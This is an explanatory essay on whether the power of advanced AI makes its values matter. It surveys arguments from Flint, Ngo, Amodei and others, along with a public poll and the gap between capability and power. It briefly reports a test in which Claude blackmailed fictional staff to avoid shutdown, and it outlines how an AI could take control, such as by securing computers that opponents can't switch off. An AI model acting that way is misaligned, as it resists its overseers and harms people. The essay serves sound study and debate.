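# Does the power of advanced AI make its values matter?

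## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to give AI systems the values that somebody wants them to have. People who work on it often appeal to the power of future AI to explain why it deserves money and talent that could go elsewhere. They argue that AI systems keep getting better at the things people do, and that in time some will be far better than people. Those systems will have a lot of power over people, and how people fare under anything powerful depends on what it tends to do with its power. So the values of these systems matter a great deal, and researchers should make them a priority.

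Call this the argument from power. It has four steps and two conclusions:

1. Capability: some AI systems will far exceed people at tasks that matter.
2. Power: such systems will have power over people.
3. Difference: the values of whatever has power over people greatly affect how people fare.
4. First conclusion (from 1, 2 and 3): the values of some AI systems will be consequential, meaning that different values would leave people better or worse off.
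5. Priority: what is consequential in this way deserves priority in research.
6. Second conclusion (from 4 and 5): research on the values of AI systems deserves priority.

Line 4 is a claim about how the world will be, and line 6 is a claim about how to spend scarce money and effort. People often treat the two conclusions as one, but someone can accept the first and reject the second. A commenter on the forum post *The basic argument for AI safety* argued roughly this way. The commenter doubted that very advanced AI was near, but added that even a 1% chance of it within a decade would not settle the matter, because plenty of people already work on AI safety and nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist yet.

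None of the six lines includes the claim that AI systems try to get power. A stronger argument, the argument from power-seeking, includes the claim that misaligned systems will try to gain power and will thereby disempower humanity. It relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power and resources help with a wide range of final goals, and that many different agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The argument from power doesn't need that thesis, because it requires only that AI systems have power, which people might have handed over to them.

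### What the words mean

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of what it is permitted or positioned to do. A surgeon whose hospital suspended her this morning is as capable as she was yesterday. The Capability step does not rely on the word "superintelligence", which has no universally agreed technical threshold, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*.

Power over people is the ability to change what they can do or how they fare, whether or not they agree. A clerk who can delay a passport application has some of this power and needs no special talent to use it. Given the examples of the clerk and the suspended surgeon, the move from Capability to Power no longer looks automatic. Skill and power often occur together, but neither is part of the other's definition.

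An AI system's values are the stable dispositions that determine which outcomes it favours when it has a choice. A route planner that always picks the fastest road, even past a primary school when children are arriving, has values in this minimal sense, whether or not it is conscious.

Alignment is the match between a system's values and the values that some group wants it to have. The group might be the system's makers, its users or people at large, and it matters which. If a bank's chatbot steers each customer towards whichever loan earns the bank the most, the bank may consider it perfectly aligned, but customers who knew about the steering would not. If the argument from power works, it gives a reason to care what values AI systems have, but it does not settle whose wishes those values should match.

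Values are consequential to the degree that changing them, with power held fixed, would change how people fare. For example, a teacher who marks exams has power over her pupils' grades. If the exam is multiple choice and she works from an answer key, it hardly matters whether she is generous or spiteful, because the key determines the grade. It matters a lot if she marks essays with no marking scheme, even though her power over the grades is the same.

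A problem has priority if the next unit of money or effort should go to it rather than to something else. A town council may agree that nothing it runs is more important than the water supply and still spend its spare money on a bridge, because the waterworks are in good order and more money would barely improve them. Leverage is how much extra work on a problem would change its outcome, and the waterworks have little of it.

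In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid but unsound.

By that standard, the shortest versions of the case for worrying about AI are not valid. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers one with a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most cognitive work.) The conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump. In the six lines above, each conclusion does follow from the lines before it, but only because Power, Difference and Priority supply what the listener has to fill in for the two-line version. A critic can accept the logic and still question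 whether each premise is true.

### Why it appeals, and where it came from

The argument requires fairly few assumptions. Someone who thinks machine consciousness is impossible can accept all of it, since a disposition is enough for the Difference step. Malice is also unnecessary, since a road builder with nothing against hedgehogs still decides what happens to them. The argument doesn't depend on a particular AI design or a sudden leap in ability. If AI systems take over lending, logistics and policing across forty years instead of one, the Power step still comes true, only later.

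Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) sets out the least that anyone has to believe to justify paying attention to AI. Flint argues that every system with power over the future of life on the planet has so far relied on humans as building blocks, and that soon some may not. If the judges, lawyers and administrators all stayed at home, the courts would stop. Google's search engine can answer a single query without human help, but it would soon fail without the people who maintain its data centres and power supply. A Mars rover works alone for a while, but it influences the future only through the humans who read its data. A system with real power that could carry on without people would be new, whether it was a goal-directed agent, a network of automated factories and government offices, or a set of emulated human minds.

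Assuming so little about AI systems limits what an argument can show about their values. Flint's argument ends in worry about how quickly humans will gain power through AI, and about an economy that deploys the technology as fast as the market allows. The values of the AI systems play almost no part in it, probably because the Difference step requires an assumption about what the systems are like, namely that their dispositions are stable enough to count as values. The argument from power therefore does make a modest assumption about AI systems, and a reader who doubts that they will have stable dispositions of any kind has a reason to stop at line 3.

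The argument draws on a comparison between humans and gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, yet their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the parallel with machines in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later named it the gorilla problem. Bostrom had laid the groundwork in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, which argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The paper also set out instrumental convergence. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, developed the comparison into the "second species" argument that AI agents much more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with human ones, could leave humanity only the second most powerful "species" on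 Earth. In its full form, Ngo's argument needs many assumptions, including that the agents have long-term, large-scale goals and that these goals conflict by default with what people want. Other writers looked for versions that assume less. Flint recalls that early discussion centered on fast take-off, a rapid jump from modest to overwhelming ability, until people saw that the situation was worrying whether take-off was fast or slow and stopped basing their arguments on its speed. He expected them to stop relying on goal-directedness too. More recently, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* offered an "ultra-minimal argument" that opens with the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time. The research group AI Impacts lists ten arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, but warns that several of them use different concepts to describe the same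 way of reaching the same catastrophe.

### The Capability step in late 2026

Capability used to be the easiest step to reject, but it is now much harder to reject outright. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, forecasters with proven records, put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025 (Williams, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A day later two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann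 Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, Claude then went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the result (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Williams calls himself a sceptic about imminent superintelligence, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments are now about how fast and how far AI will go, rather than its direction.

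People still disagree about how far success on tasks that a computer can check carries over to work where success is hard to define. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added tasks where success is hard to define to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

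Figures from inside the AI companies are just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and that estimates of this task length extrapolated from benchmarks are more than thirty times too long.

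METR's separate study of Anthropic points the other way. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the study found that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It also found that by October 2026 the speedup was mostly due to AI itself, though human researchers still controlled the process. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top.

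Weak judgment does not refute the Capability step, which concerns only some systems and only tasks that matter. It may be a stronger objection to the next step, because running a ministry or a company, unlike proving a theorem, gives power over other people and involves many decisions that no program can mark right or wrong.

So a reader who accepts Capability still has most of the argument to assess. What would an AI system have to be able to do, and what would people have to let it do, before it had power over them? If law, instructions and competitors constrain the system, how much do its values still affect what happens? Would it seek more power than people gave it, and how likely is catastrophe if it did? If something is important, does it follow that the next grant should go to it? Would it be wiser to limit the power of AI systems than to work on their values, or are the two inseparable?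 If some system is going to hold power over people, whose values should it have, and would good values be enough to make that power acceptable?

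## Published arguments that start from AI's power

Besides the forum post *The basic argument for AI safety*, several published arguments start from the power of AI systems. One writer concludes that it matters what AI systems value, another that humans are about to gain power too quickly, and a third that humans will lose control of their future. The conclusions differ because each writer adds different premises to the claim about power, and some of the arguments have no premise about what AI systems value.

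### Power that people hand over

The version closest to the Power and Difference steps covers ordinary software as well as superintelligence. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, study AI agents that take instructions in everyday language, then plan and carry out a series of actions for a user. Every technology affects what people can do, so they need to explain why values deserve more attention in AI than in, say, railways. An earlier chapter, Gabriel and Ghazavi's *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), had already asked whether AI is special in this respect. The 2024 answer is short:

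1. People increasingly use AI systems to make consequential decisions in high-stakes settings.
2. These systems increasingly act on their own, with significant "degrees of freedom".
3. So value alignment is especially important for AI systems.

The first line is the Power step, but Gabriel and colleagues reach it without the Capability step. Their examples come from areas such as criminal justice, policing, healthcare and mortgage lending, where algorithms have already fallen short of principles like equal treatment before the law. A program that scores defendants can affect who gets bail without being wiser than a judge, as long as the court relies on the score.

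The second line adds discretion, the range of choices that instructions, law, competition and oversight leave open to a system. The Difference step depends on discretion, because an AI system with a lot of power but no freedom of action would be like the teacher who marks from an answer key.

The conclusion compares AI with other technologies, not research on AI values with other uses of the same money, so the argument doesn't establish Priority. The values of AI systems also account for only part of the danger that Gabriel and colleagues describe. An agent might pursue a dangerous objective because its designers specified the goal badly, or because somebody told it to. A system that runs essential infrastructure might fail. Better values might lead an agent to refuse a dangerous order, but they would do little about such a failure.

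All of these can still count as misalignment, because the chapter defines the word broadly. An aligned system has to suit its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them, or itself, at another's expense, or if it harms people and benefits nobody, as some malfunctions do. The bank chatbot that steers customers towards the most profitable loans is therefore misaligned, even if it serves the bank well. The argument's conclusion is about something wider than AI systems' dispositions, which matters to anyone citing it in support of research on them.

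### Systems that run without people

Flint's essay starts from power on a larger scale. Flint calls a system powerful if a small change to its design would have a far larger effect on the future of life on the planet. Flint then makes four cases, for attention, concern, intervention and action. The case for attention is that AI may produce the first powerful systems that don't have humans as building blocks.

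The argument supports only paying attention to advanced AI. If astronomers found an object in the solar system that was nothing like a planet, moon or comet, they would have good reason to study it, but no reason yet to be alarmed.

Flint's case for concern is mainly about people. Humans seek power, and when they can build something that gives them influence, they usually build it and use it. They are also good at improving things such as aeroplanes and cookware by trial and error, but they have never been able to improve human minds this way. Every powerful system so far has included people, so nobody could improve it at every level. A system without people would not have this limit, and its power could grow over years or decades. Humanity would then gain power quickly, at least for a while. The argument does not depend on whether humanity loses that power to machines within minutes or keeps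 it for good.

Flint also argues from history that humans' large gains in power over the past few thousand years have increased existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Flint leaves AI out of this comparison to avoid circular reasoning. By default, Flint expects another rapid gain in power to raise the risk again, much as it would be dangerous to give a teenager sudden wealth and the ability to remake the physical world.

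The historical evidence is weaker than it seems. For most of those millennia humans had no means of wiping themselves out, so most of the increase in risk comes from a few recent technologies such as nuclear weapons. Flint concedes that some rapid gains in power have reduced existential risk, and claims only that such gains increase it by default.

Flint's case for intervention is that companies deploy machine learning about as fast as their economic incentives lead them to. It would be a remarkable coincidence if market forces produced the wisest pace for rolling out nuclear weapons, and Flint thinks the same is true of AI. Flint also argues for action on the grounds that nobody understands AI development well enough to rule out every course of action that might help.

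This last case shows very little, just as knowing that one of ten thousand keys on a ring may well open a door doesn't tell anyone which key to try. The four cases give no reason to prefer work on AI systems' values to a slower rollout. For someone who worries that humans will gain power too fast, a slower rollout seems the more natural response, because perfectly obedient AI would increase human power at least as quickly as disobedient AI, and probably more quickly. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, judged that Flint's argument basically works but establishes only that AI risk is worth looking into. The reviewer thought people would need much more specific arguments to justify what they do about the risk, especially in alignment.

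*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* assumes even less. Its first premise is that AI will probably transform every aspect of life faster than anything since humans first appeared. Its second is that rapid change is hard to steer, particularly when the technology is new and powerful parties have conflicting interests. It concludes only that things could turn out very badly for human flourishing. In line with these premises, it recommends governments that can respond to the unexpected, a deep understanding of the technology, peace and the rule of law. Its last suggestion, offered as speculation, is AI systems wiser than today's humans.

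AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* raises an objection to a similar argument, which is based on the size of AI's effects alone. Continuing to produce electricity also has enormous effects, compared with stopping, but nobody regards electricity producers as an existential threat. An argument that AI is dangerous therefore also needs some reason to expect its effects to be bad.

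### The second species

The second species argument is the developed form of the comparison with gorillas. AI Impacts sets it out in four lines:

1. Humans dominate other animals primarily because they are better at thinking and coordinating.
2. So if another "species" appeared with better abilities than humans, it would dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

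This adds an account of how Capability leads to Power, by the route that humans took. The four lines leave out what AI systems would do with their dominance. AI Impacts' fuller treatment, *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, adds to the second line that the future will lose most of its value once humans lose control of it. The other premises don't support that addition. A more capable species that cared about people might look after the future rather well, so the argument needs a reason to think that AI won't care about people in that way.

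*AGI safety from first principles* adds the premise that AI goals will conflict with human ones by default. Ngo argues that this is because human desires are complicated and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. The goals could become large in scale because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour and some goals will generalise. The premise about conflict is much stronger than the Difference step, which requires only that an AI's values make a difference, whatever they are. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Ngo's argument is enough to show that humanity has work to do if it wants aligned AI, a stronger conclusion than the newsletter had accepted from Flint's argument. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include the whole question of values in the second of their two premises, that AI systems will destroy humanity if they become extremely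 powerful. The extra premises bring the argument closer to alignment research, but they also give a sceptic more claims to dispute.

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts*, reproduce an earlier version by Ngo, who argues that entities much more intelligent than humans will end up controlling the future unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it, and that nobody has discovered any so far. Someone who accepts this could still look for ways to keep AI systems away from power without trying to shape their values.

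Most of the objections concern the first line. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, as AI Impacts points out, but it would be odd to say they dominate moths. A calculator is better at sums than any human but doesn't dominate anyone, so a defender has to specify which abilities matter. Humans may also owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store what they learn and pass it on. But AI might well have that advantage too, since copies of an AI system could, as Ngo notes, work together and learn from one another.

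Another objection is that powerful countries today control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually regained their independence. This somewhat weakens a prediction of extinction, but it hardly weakens the Power step. Colonised people spent generations under someone else's power, and how they lived depended heavily on what their rulers wanted, which if anything supports the Difference step.

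Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* also questions the idea that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones extinct. It argues that even a general superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints on any path to human extinction, and that these would help people recognise when the risk was urgent enough to prioritise. Relying on them is a reasonable way to avoid spending money too early, if they are visible and leave enough time to act.

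The comparison with other species also has a weakness that Carlsmith mentions when discussing the similar comparison with aliens, which is that people build the AI systems. Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, whereas AI companies train their systems and can try to influence the goals those systems end up with. Alignment researchers hope to make that influence work. The comparison may therefore be a better guide to what is at stake than to what will probably happen. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the comparison. He expected two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict, and thought that a merger between humans and machines was probably the best outcome available.

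The version without a premise about goals seems to be less common among people who argue about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the chains of reasoning behind opinions on the subject. Fourteen chains, from twelve speakers, ran from misaligned goals to the elimination of humanity. Six chains, from four speakers, started from a gap in intelligence, went on to the claim that humans cannot control or negotiate with something far more capable, and ended in manipulation, abuse and catastrophe. This second argument leaves out the same step as the four lines above, because an AI system that could manipulate everyone would still need some disposition to do it.

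### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei makes AI's disposition the central question. He describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The computing resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He imagines the adviser reporting that this is the most serious national security threat in a century, possibly ever.

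The adviser has five worries, and only the first concerns what the country itself wants. The second is that terrorists will use obedient geniuses to cause destruction, and the third is that a dictator or a company will use them to seize power. The fourth is mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth, which could follow even if the country traded peacefully. The fifth is that the world will change so fast that it becomes unstable. The last four worries would remain even if the system did exactly what its owners asked.

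The argument behind the first worry goes roughly like this:

1. There is a decent chance that AI of this kind arrives within a year or two, and a very strong chance within the next few years.
2. Such AI would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.
3. AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, so nobody can be confident that they would not choose to.
4. So misalignment is a real risk, and worth significant costs to reduce.

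Amodei defends the second line against the objection that AI systems have no bodies. He replies that they could take over existing robots or design new ones, and that people already act on behalf of others they have never met. For the third line, he relies on behaviour in tests. In one experiment, when researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. He rejects the stronger claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, and he doesn't think misalignment is even probable from first principles. He worries that systems might combine intelligence, agency and persistence while being hard to control.

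This version does address AI values and includes a proposal for shaping them. The first of Amodei's four defences is better training, including a "constitution", a document of values and principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. It explains broad values instead of listing every permitted and forbidden act, because millions of people talk to Claude about so many subjects that nobody could write a complete list in advance. This is a small example of the Difference step, since Claude's values determine what it does when no rule applies. The other defences are to look inside models for signs of trouble, to monitor how they behave in use, and to coordinate across the industry, with legislation.

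The word "country" suggests that the copies would act together, since countries have governments and their citizens can usually do so. But millions of copies of a model, each busy with a different customer's task, might have no common purpose. Amodei stipulates that the copies can work independently or together, and admits that the analogy is imperfect because their motivations could range from obedient to very strange. The second line holds only if the copies act together, and it is harder to show that they would than that they could. Amodei also runs a company that benefits if customers and investors believe AI will soon be this capable, which is a reason to check the first line against other people's forecasts.

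Amodei has since used the same country of geniuses to support different proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He refers to the "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world" and fears that dangerous actors could use AI to seize control by surprise. One of his examples is an automated drone army, which is dangerous because it would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. His remedies include accountability rules for autonomous weapons, mandatory outside testing of the largest models, and government power to block a model's release if it poses unacceptable risks in certain areas. These proposals concern the values of AI systems much less than the earlier essay did.

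### How the public responded

Many arguments omit AI's own goals. Only one of the ten on the AI Impacts list has a premise about them. Another argument on the list compares humanity to a child king whose advisers are so much more competent that he cannot look after his own interests, whatever his official powers. A third, "human non-alignment", is about human values. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian may agree on today's policies, but if AI gave one of them unlimited power, the other two might regard the result as a catastrophe.

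Katja Grace and Nathan Young, two of the list's three authors, polled about 570 members of the American public to learn how such arguments affect people who don't study AI. The poll ran in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The eleventh argument was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

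In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Grace and Young dropped the counterarguments in later rounds, and estimates rose overall. Participants in the main round started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Of these participants, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, and the average for the ten real arguments rose by about 1.3%. The difference between rounds suggests that the counterarguments mattered, but the first round was very small and Grace and Young were comparing separate rounds.

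The arguments that raised participants' estimates of the risk most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, including human non-alignment and the development of catastrophic tools. The second species argument was in the group just below, and the argument from large impacts did about as badly as its authors expected. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, possibly because it cited experts who put the risk at around 5%, lower than many participants' starting estimates.

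This ranking is unreliable. With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people would have read each argument in the main round. The music argument ranked third from bottom at raising estimates but third from top at being compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Participants also gave substantially lower initial estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Grace and Young call the poll small and scrappy and warn that they did no careful analysis or error checking. Even a careful poll would show only which arguments persuade people, and the music result suggests that this has little to do with whether an argument supports its conclusion.

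The table sets the main versions side by side.

| Version | Premises used | Conclusion drawn | Do AI values appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues | AI systems make high-stakes decisions and have freedom in how they act | Value alignment is especially important for AI | Yes, in the conclusion |
| Flint | AI may have power without human parts; humans will gain power quickly; quick gains raise existential risk; the market sets the pace; something would probably help | AI risk deserves attention and action | No |
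| *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* | AI will bring rapid change; rapid change is hard to steer | A very bad outcome is possible | No |
| Second species, as AI Impacts lists it | Humans dominate through superior abilities; AI will surpass those abilities | AI will dominate humans | No |
| Second species, in *AGI safety from first principles* | AI will be far more intelligent, and will have large-scale goals that conflict with human ones by default | Humanity could lose the ability to create a worthwhile future | Yes, as a premise |
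| Amodei, first worry | Very capable AI may arrive soon, could probably take over if it chose to, and is hard to predict | Misalignment is a real risk, though not inevitable | Yes, as the central question |

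## What it means for an AI system to have power over people

The second species argument and Amodei's country of geniuses both move quickly from what AI systems can do to the power they would have. A common definition of intelligence makes this inference look stronger than it is. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Presidents get a lot done mostly because other people carry out their orders. If "intelligence" includes having people who obey you, a superintelligent system has power by definition. But then proving a famous theorem is weak evidence of intelligence, since nobody has to obey a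 mathematician, and the gap between skill and power remains, now in the Capability step.

### Power to, power over and authority

The Power step is about power over people, which depends on facts about the people as well as the system. A locksmith has the power to open a front door. If someone loses their keys at midnight and no other locksmith answers the phone, she also has power over that person, because they now depend on the skill she already had. The AI researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues have mathematically measured the power to do things, roughly as how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals.

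In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Steven Lukes objected in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that researchers who thought of power this way looked mainly at open disputes and who won them. Powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up, or shape what others want so that they never think of objecting. AI systems could have all three kinds of power. A recruitment system might reject a woman's application for an engineering job, or it might never show her the advert. Or a chatbot she has confided in since school might have convinced her that engineering was not for her, so she won't feel she has anything to complain about.

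The philosopher Seth Lazar, who writes about AI and power, similarly counts effects on people's interests, options, beliefs and desires as power over them. Much of his work concerns the systems online platforms use to decide what people see, where the company behind the software has much of the power. Likewise, if a bank writes a lending rule and a program applies it, the bank has power over applicants through the program. Whether the program has power too is partly a matter of wording, but an applicant who wants a different result should complain to the bank.

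Having power is different from using it. A judge has the power to send people to prison even on a day when she acquits everyone. Lukes first treated power as something that exists only in use, and later called that a mistake. So an AI system that behaves well may still have power over people, and some political theorists object to such unused power, which they call domination. But a system has power only if it can act as things stand. Almost anyone could rule a country if its army obeyed them, but most people don't have that power. Similarly, an AI system that would run a hospital well has no power over the patients if the hospital won't let it.

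Lukes also warned against confusing power with the resources people use to get it. The United States had far more weapons than North Vietnam and still didn't get its way. An AI system's capability is a resource in the same sense.

Authority is a recognised right to decide. A referee has the authority to send off a much stronger player, whereas a mugger has power but no authority. Authority can give a lot of power to a system with little capability, such as a crude program that scores defendants for a court.

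### From capability to power

A capable AI system could gain power over people in three ways. People may delegate decisions to it, it may influence what they think and do, or it may take control of something against their wishes.

Delegating a decision to an AI system requires someone with the authority to give it access to whatever carries out the decision, such as a hospital's booking system. AI systems generally can't own property or sign contracts in their own name, so they have to rely on the legal standing of a person or company. The people who delegate also need to trust the system enough to stop checking everything, and its average performance is a poor guide to whether they can. A bookkeeping program that gets 95% of entries right is easy to work with if all its mistakes are on foreign invoices, but much harder if they could be anywhere. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes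 a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

An AI system can influence people without any legal standing, but it needs a way to reach them and some of their time and attention. It also helps if no equally good speaker is arguing the other side.

Taking control requires less permission than other ways of gaining power over people, but more of nearly everything else. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers has some control, but the company can usually still disconnect the servers. To control people for long, a system would need computers that its opponents couldn't switch off, money, people or robots to do physical work, and some way of dealing with the police and the army. It would also have to be disposed to try to take control, which isn't necessary if people hand decisions over to it.

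These routes can combine. A system that talks a manager into giving it the company's passwords has used influence to gain access.

### Why skill may not be enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that intelligence is one source of power among many others, such as money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. She knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence will eventually beat advantages in all the others, and among humans it doesn't seem to. Elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than average, and an IQ of 130 is associated with very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra earnings.

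Grace argues that human ability often varies a lot, in response to the objection that all humans are about equally clever, so differences between them can't show much. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be from 400 to 2,800 points.

Her better argument compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he lives in a society that has stored up knowledge and made it easy to trade and coordinate. An AI system can read much of that knowledge, but its ability to trade and coordinate depends on the role people give it. If it works for a company without wages, the company keeps the proceeds. Such a system could do the work of a thousand lawyers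 for a year without gaining any money, votes or friends.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they break intelligence down into capability and power, and use the distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. They expect people to spend more and more of their jobs working with AI and controlling it.

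Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. If a model became ten times better at inventing drugs overnight, each drug would still need a clinical trial.

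The restatement makes two concessions. Narayanan and Kapoor had blamed a cognitive bias for the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast. They now think the feeling has a real basis, because new abilities reach users at once and people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them, though they still insist that access is different from use. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.

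They write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. The "should be" matters because many of these limits last only as long as people maintain them. For example, a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription keeps an AI system from prescribing until a health service that is short of doctors drops the rule. Grace, Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that capability doesn't guarantee power. But whether a capable AI system gains power depends a good deal on what people do, and they may have strong reasons to drop the limits.

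### Copies, speed and the incentive to delegate

Unlike a human genius, an AI model can be copied. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace points out that the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing* notes that each AI model can run millions of times on thousands of machines. A hundred thousand copies of von Neumann, each thinking many times faster than the original, might have shortened the project considerably, although they would still have had to wait for the uranium to be produced.

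Grace accepts that quantity matters. She thinks all AI systems together probably couldn't take over the world if they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. Her argument is therefore much stronger when applied to one clever machine than to an enormous workforce of them.

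Even when an AI has many copies, the power may belong to whoever owns them. AI Prospects describes current AI as a pool of resources rather than an entity, and resources normally add to their owner's power. A hundred thousand obedient AI assistants, for example, would make a law firm powerful. The assistants' own power becomes a serious question once the partners can no longer follow what they do, or can't stop them without seriously harming the firm.

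Ordinary incentives could give an AI system power over people. A trading firm that waits for a person to approve every order may lose business to one that doesn't. A manager who overrules the software has to explain herself if she is wrong, but she can blame the software if she follows it. After enough decisions like these, the software runs a large part of the business without anyone having chosen to put it in charge.

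Grace's main counterargument is that an employer who can't tell what an AI system's values are has some reason to prefer a person, or a simpler tool, even if the AI does the job as well as a person. This should protect many jobs where the AI is only slightly better, but fewer where it costs a hundredth as much. Grace grants that AI systems could be useful enough for people to accept the risk.

The dispute is partly about how quickly advanced AI will spread. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it will spread slowly once it exists. A slow spread would give people years to notice which decisions they should not have handed over to AI, while a fast one would require them to get many of those choices right the first time.

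### How much people have delegated

Courts and lenders already act on algorithmic scores, so AI systems have some delegated power over people, often with very modest capabilities. People have only recently started to hand AI systems so much open-ended work.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those models rated Claude's share too high, they may have done so for both months, so the rise is easier to believe than the exact level. Delegation should also go fastest at an AI company, since the staff know the systems well and a program can check many of the results. Researchers who supervise the work can still take it back, so the figure is better evidence that people trust Claude than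 that they have lost power to it.

The number of people who use AI is even less informative about its power over them. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for many this meant tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old for AI, but the distinction still matters, because a program that settles a diagnosis has far more power over the patient than one that types up the consultation.

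### How well AI persuades

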